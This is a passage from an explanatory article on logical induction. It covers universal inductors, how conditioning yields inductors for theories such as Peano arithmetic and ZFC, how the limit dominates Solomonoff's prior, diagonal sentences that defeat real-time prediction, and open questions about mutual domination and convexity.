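Garrabrant and colleagues don't give a running time for their program, because it depends on the order in which the program lists traders and fractions. The program is clearly very slow. The brute-force method in the proof tests one set of prices by checking every way of marking the traded sentences true or false, and each extra sentence doubles the number of ways. Restricting the market to faster traders would make the program quicker, but it would also learn fewer patterns. The program also doesn't prioritize questions, whereas a doctor would want to work out the implications of the most likely diseases first. The paper describes the system as "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

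The best argument for the criterion is that so many desirable properties follow from it. Garrabrant and colleagues collected 17 properties that earlier writers had wanted from a theory of logical uncertainty. They designed their system for only two of these, computability and resistance to exploitation by efficient traders, and proved formal versions of ten others from the criterion. This is good evidence that the criterion captures part of good mathematical reasoning. It is much weaker evidence that a reasoner with limited time should imitate the program, because several of the ten hold only in the limit or with errors that may shrink very slowly.

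### Track records and arguments

Later researchers have tried to estimate mathematical quantities without a market. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) builds on a 2022 proposal by Paul Christiano and colleagues. The proposed estimators take explicit heuristic arguments as input and presume that two quantities are independent unless an argument shows otherwise. For example, someone who knows only that two large numbers each have a 1/10 chance of being prime would estimate a 1/100 chance that both are, then revise that estimate on learning that the second number is the first plus 2.

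The paper contrasts this deductive approach with the inductive approach of a logical inductor, which gives more weight to algorithms that have done well so far. The difference matters for explanation because a heuristic argument gives a reason to expect a particular claim to be true, and other people can examine and correct that reason. A market price may be high only because the traders who favour the claim have a good record, and the price doesn't show how their strategies relate to the claim.

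The market remains a standard reference point. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, presents it as one answer to a problem with programs that cooperate only if they can prove a required statement within a fixed budget. Such a program treats a statement it nearly proved the same as one for which it found no support, whereas a logical inductor could give the two different prices.

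## Universal inductors, and how they compare with Solomonoff's prior

The prices of a logical inductor obey the laws of probability only in the limit. Garrabrant and colleagues give an example in which the market on day 17 prices "A and B" at 12p and B alone at 1p. Dividing the first price by the second would make the probability of A given B equal to 12, so they cap conditional probabilities at 1. Soon after their paper appeared, Garrabrant proposed a variant, the universal inductor, whose probabilities are consistent every day.

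A universal inductor is an infinite sequence of probability distributions P1, P2, P3, … over infinite bit strings. It meets two conditions:

1. A program can calculate P_n(x), the probability on day n that the infinite string begins with x, for every day n and every finite string x.
2. We treat "bit 1 is a 1", "bit 2 is a 1" and so on as basic sentences and build others from them with "and", "or" and "not". The probabilities of these sentences, read as prices, form a logical inductor for an empty deductive process.

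An empty deductive process never adds anything to its list, so every infinite bit string remains a plausible world for ever.

Garrabrant stated the main properties without proof: universal inductors exist, their distributions converge to a distribution P∞, this limit dominates Solomonoff's prior, and conditioning turns a universal inductor into a logical inductor for any consistent theory. The last three follow from theorems in the paper, because a universal inductor is a logical inductor. Existence needs a separate argument, because the paper's program gives only finitely many sentences a non-zero price each day, so its prices can't come from a distribution over infinite strings. Garrabrant said a similar construction would work, which is plausible because without axioms a program can keep its prices consistent by using a distribution over finitely many bits at a time.

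### One inductor for every theory

To reason about arithmetic, we assign a bit to each arithmetical sentence that isn't built from simpler sentences using "and", "or" or "not". This includes sentences that begin with "every". An infinite bit string then marks each of these sentences true or false. Most strings are inconsistent. For example, some mark G, "every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes", as true and H, "100 is the sum of two primes", as false, although G implies H.

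Conditioning removes such strings. Each day, we discard those that contradict the theorems listed so far and rescale the probabilities of the rest. The list has to cover the logic of "every" and "some" as well as the axioms of arithmetic, or nothing would connect G with H. Suppose that we start with equal probabilities for the four combinations of G and H, and ignore any daily changes in the underlying distribution:

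| Theorems listed | Both true | Only G | Only H | Neither | Probability of G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| If G, then H | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| If G, then H; H | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

The last step resembles Peirce's schema. G would make H a matter of course, and learning H raises the probability of G from 1/3 to 1/2.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that conditioning a logical inductor on a growing list of sentences gives a logical inductor for the enlarged theory, if the list is consistent with the original theory and a polynomial-time program can generate it. Their proof converts any trader that exploits the new market into one that exploits the old one. Let T be the statement that everything on today's list is true, and suppose "A and T" costs 10p and T costs 20p, so A costs 50p in the new market. When the original trader buys a share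 in A, the converted trader buys a share in "A and T" and sells half a share in T, at no net cost. If T is true, it gains 50p if A is true and loses 50p if A is false, the same as buying A at 50p. If T is false, both holdings are worthless and it breaks even.

We can therefore get logical inductors for different theories by conditioning one universal inductor on their theorems, which is why Garrabrant called it universal. Conditioning on the theorems of Peano arithmetic gives a logical inductor for arithmetic, and conditioning on those of ZFC, the standard axioms for set theory, gives one for sets.

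The method would break down if the probability of T shrank towards 0 as the list grew. If the axioms of ZFC were like independent coin tosses, the first 100 would all be true with probability 2^−100. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that in a logical inductor, for any consistent list that a program can produce, the limiting probability that the first n sentences are all true stays above some positive constant, however large n is. Otherwise, a cautious trader like the one that stops a single price from falling to 0 could exploit the market by buying shares in longer and longer conjunctions.

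Solomonoff's prior lacks this property. The probability it gives to the growing list of Peano arithmetic's axioms shrinks to 0, so its probabilities conditional on that list may not be well behaved.

### Beating Solomonoff's prior in the limit

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that for some positive constant c and every finite string x,

P∞(x) ≥ c × M(x)

Suppose instead that the limiting price of some string is far below a thousandth of its probability under M. A trader with £1 can run the program that approximates M from below and buy shares in any string that costs less than a thousandth of the current estimate. The estimates never exceed M, so every pound it spends buys shares worth over £1,000 on average, weighting the possible outcomes by M. M's weights add up to at most 1, so the shares are worth at least that average in some world, and the empty deductive process never rules that world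 out. If P∞ did not dominate M, the trader could repeat this with larger and larger factors and smaller and smaller budgets, and so exploit the market.

P∞'s log loss on any string therefore exceeds M's by at most a fixed number of bits. The domination is strict, because for any number, however large, P∞ gives some string more than that many times the probability M gives it.

To prove this, Garrabrant and colleagues use strings with one bit for every program. A string is valid if it has a 1 for every program that outputs 1 and stops, and a 0 for every program that outputs 0 and stops. The other bits can be anything. No program can write a valid string, because another program could then look up its own bit in that string and output the opposite. But a program can list all the required bits by running every program in parallel, so P∞ gives the valid strings a positive total probability.

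M gives the valid strings a total probability of 0. If it gave them 10 per cent, we could choose finitely many beginnings that include all the valid strings and have a total probability of at most 12 per cent. To find the bit for a given program, we would approximate M from below until strings with these beginnings, long enough to include that bit, had a total of at least 8 per cent. We would then choose the bit with the larger share, at least 4 per cent. If a valid string required the other bit, all the valid strings would have to fit into the remaining 8 per cent at most, which is less than their 10 per cent. The chosen bit would therefore always be allowed, so a program could write a valid string, which is impossible.

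*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* gives another example, the set of strings that mark every arithmetical sentence true or false without contradicting Peano arithmetic. This partly fills a gap in Solomonoff's list of hypotheses. Suppose an alien has a box that answers every question about arithmetic. P∞ gives a positive probability to the hypothesis that its answers will never contradict the axioms, while M gives it probability 0. The theorem doesn't guarantee a positive probability for the stronger hypothesis that the box is always right, because no program can list all the truths of arithmetic.

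### Predicting in real time

P∞ is only limit-computable, so a forecaster has to use the current day's distribution. Suppose one bit arrives each day, and on day n the forecaster uses P_n to predict the next bit from those seen so far. This method is computable, so Putnam's construction gives a computable sequence that defeats it, with a loss of at least a million bits after a million days.

On the same sequence, P∞ loses only a finite number of bits in total, because the sequence has a program. If the program is 1,000 bits long and the constant c is 2^−100, the total loss is at most 1,100 bits. The two results are compatible because domination doesn't guarantee that the inductor reaches good probabilities in time to forecast. On some much later day, the inductor will give high conditional probabilities to most of the first 10,000 bits, but the forecaster needed them before the bits arrived.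 Delaying each prediction until day n² or day 2^n wouldn't help, because the method would still be computable and we could construct another sequence against it.

Putnam's construction doesn't show how bad the predictions are. A forecaster who gave each correct bit a probability of 0.1, for example, would lose 3.3 bits a day. When the construction is written in sentences, we can find the inductor's loss using the theorem about sentences that refer to their own prices, once we have conditioned on Peano arithmetic so that sentences can describe the inductor's calculations. Let D_n be the sentence "D_n costs less than 50p on day n". The price of D_n on day n converges to 50p as n grows, so the inductor's loss approaches 1 bit per sentence, which is no worse in the long run than tossing a coin.

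The guarantee against exploitation also holds. No polynomial-time trader can make an unlimited profit from these sentences at limited risk, and the proportion of them that are true keeps returning to near one half. But the inductor no longer does as well as every computable predictor, since a predictor with enough time to calculate the prices would get every sentence right.

Another logical inductor can do this. *The set of logical inductors is not convex*, a short online proof, describes one whose traders have enough time to calculate the first inductor's prices. For large n, its price for D_n on day n is close to £1 if D_n is true and close to £0 if it is false. But this inductor has diagonal sentences of its own. According to *logical predictors cannot dominate their own complexity class*, a predictor with a given time limit can't do asymptotically as well as every other predictor with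 that limit. A predictor might still match all those with much less time, but the post doesn't establish whether one exists.

### Hypotheses and traders

A program can calculate a universal inductor's probabilities for any given day, but it can only approximate M's predictions. This is less of an advantage than it seems, because the approximations converge to M's predictions if the program runs more programs for longer each day. The universal inductor's advantage is that its daily probabilities have to satisfy the logical induction criterion.

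| | Solomonoff's prior | Universal inductor |
|---|---|---|
| What a program can calculate | Estimates with an unknown error | Each day's distribution, as accurately as we like |
| What is only limit-computable | M's predictions | The limiting distribution, P∞ |
| What the system combines | Hypotheses that give every string a probability | Betting strategies that run in polynomial time |
| Guarantee for the exact prior or the limit | Loses at most a fixed number of bits more than any hypothesis in the mixture | The same, with a different constant |
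| Guarantee for the probabilities we can use | Depends on how we approximate M | No polynomial-time trader exploits them |
| What somebody has to choose | A universal machine | The traders' time limit, order and budgets, and how to search for prices |

The criterion applies to the whole sequence of prices, not just its limit. A trader could exploit even a market that offered the perfected probabilities of P∞ every day. The trader goes through all the finite strings, buying £1 of shares in each and selling them at the same price before moving on, so it never risks more than £1. At least one string of length 20 costs no more than a millionth of a pound per share, so £1 of its shares could be worth about £1 million, and longer strings offer even larger possible gains. The trader need not collect this money, because the definition of exploitation counts what its shares would be worth in any plausible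 world. This suggests that the criterion may be too strict.

Solomonoff's hypotheses have to give a probability to every string, whereas a trader can bet on one regularity and ignore everything else. Suppose the data consist of 1,000 pairs of bits. A complicated rule determines the first bit of each pair, and the second bit copies the first. One hypothesis uses the complicated rule but treats the second bits as coin tosses, while another uses the copying rule but treats the first bits as coin tosses. Each has a log loss of 1,000 bits, and so does a mixture that gives them equal weight. In a market, one trader can bet on the first bits and another on whether the bits in each pair match, and together they push both prices towards the right values. Solomonoff's full mixture avoids the problem because it also includes a program that combines the two rules, but a market doesn't need any single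 trader to use both.

Neither trader describes a process that could have produced the data, so a trader is a worse candidate for an explanation than a program. With Solomonoff's prior, we could at least look for the program with the most weight and ask what it represents, whereas the richest trader in a universal inductor might only have exploited an inconsistency between two prices.

Explanations can instead be among the sentences that traders bet on. If our language has a sentence for "there is an eighth planet", and our axioms connect planets to the recorded positions of Uranus, the hypothesis has its own price, and we can see how that price changes when we condition on the observations. This is harder with the universal prior, because we would have to work out which programs contain the planet and add up their weights. But somebody still has to supply the language and the axioms, which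 is a large part of explaining anything. The price would also be only a probability, and we would need a further reason to regard the planet as the cause of the irregularities in Uranus's orbit.

Garrabrant and colleagues also prove a form of Occam's razor for sentences. If the axioms don't refute a sentence A, then

P∞(A) ≥ C × 2^−κ(A)

where κ(A) is the length of the shortest program that produces the sentence and C is a positive constant. This prevents short sentences from becoming too improbable, but it doesn't make them more probable than long ones. The bound holds for every logical inductor and every universal machine, although C depends on both.

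### What is arbitrary in a universal inductor

The definition of a universal inductor doesn't require a choice of universal machine, but many different inductors satisfy it. The paper's construction lists the traders in some order and gives them budgets, and a different list can lead to different prices. The time limit on traders is also a choice. *Logical inductors contain logical inductors over other complexity classes* shows that this choice is partly about pace, because if we take an inductor built for polynomial-time traders and keep only certain days, spaced further and further apart, the result also resists exponential-time traders.

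The choice of inductor can affect even the limiting probabilities. Suppose we want the price of a sentence that the axioms neither prove nor refute to converge to 30p. We can add a trader to the construction that buys whenever the price is below 30p and sells whenever it is above, without the small budget that limits the other traders. If the price settled below 30p, this trader would keep buying forever and gain without limit in the worlds where the sentence is true. The other traders can lose at most £2 between them, so the combined trader would also gain without limit, which the construction prevents. A similar argument shows that the price can't settle above 30p.

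This works for any fraction between 0 and 1, and for the probabilities of any finite set of beginnings. We could build a universal inductor that gives a limiting probability of 99.9 per cent to ten green emeralds being followed by a blue one. If two theories make the same predictions, as Einstein's and Lorentz's do, and the axioms don't settle whether there is an ether, the sentence "there is an ether" could have a limiting price of 1p in one inductor and 99p in another. Unlike Solomonoff's mixture, a universal inductor gives the sentence a probability of its own, but the logical induction criterion doesn't determine that probability.

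### Do two universal inductors dominate each other?

Garrabrant left open whether the limits of any two universal inductors dominate each other. For limits P∞ and Q∞, the question is whether there is always a positive constant ε such that

Q∞(x) > ε × P∞(x)

for every finite string x, and likewise with P∞ and Q∞ exchanged. He added, without proof, that this is equivalent to the same question about two logical inductors for the same theory.

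Any two universal priors dominate each other because, as Wood and colleagues define them, dominating semimeasures dominate every semimeasure in their own class. This reasoning fails for universal inductors because P∞ doesn't belong to the class of semicomputable semimeasures that it dominates. P∞ also can't dominate every distribution at its own level of computability. *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* proves that no limit-computable semimeasure dominates all the limit-computable measures. P∞ therefore fails to dominate some limit-computable measure, but that measure may not be the limit of a universal inductor.

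The set of all these limits is dense in a weak sense, since for any distribution and any finite set of beginnings, some universal inductor's limit comes as close as we like to the distribution's probabilities for those beginnings. This doesn't answer Garrabrant's question, because a small enough ε can always cover a finite number of differences. In a stronger sense, the set is not dense. If no program can approximate an infinite string in the limit, every universal inductor's limit gives that string probability 0, so none comes close to a distribution that gives it probability 1.

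The average of two logical inductors need not be a logical inductor. The first inductor prices the diagonal sentence D_n at about 50p, while the slower one described above prices it at nearly £1 if it is true and nearly £0 if it is false. Their average prices true sentences at about 75p and false ones at about 25p. A fast trader that can't work out which sentences are true can still buy those priced above 50p and sell the rest, gaining about 25p each time.

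The limits don't form a convex set either: some weighted averages of two limits are not limits. Sam Eisenstat raised the question in *SamEisenstat comments on The set of Logical Inductors is not Convex*, and someone replied with a counting argument. We can list all the inductors and their limits because each inductor has a program, but two different limits have too many weighted averages to list. The argument doesn't settle whether averages with rational or computable weights are always limits.

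It still appears to be an open question whether the limits of any two universal inductors dominate each other. If they do, the convergence theorem for universal priors also applies to these limits, so two people using different limits would, with probability 1, eventually make nearly the same predictions. If they don't, then for some pair of universal inductors, there are strings on which one limit loses more bits than the other by an arbitrarily large margin.
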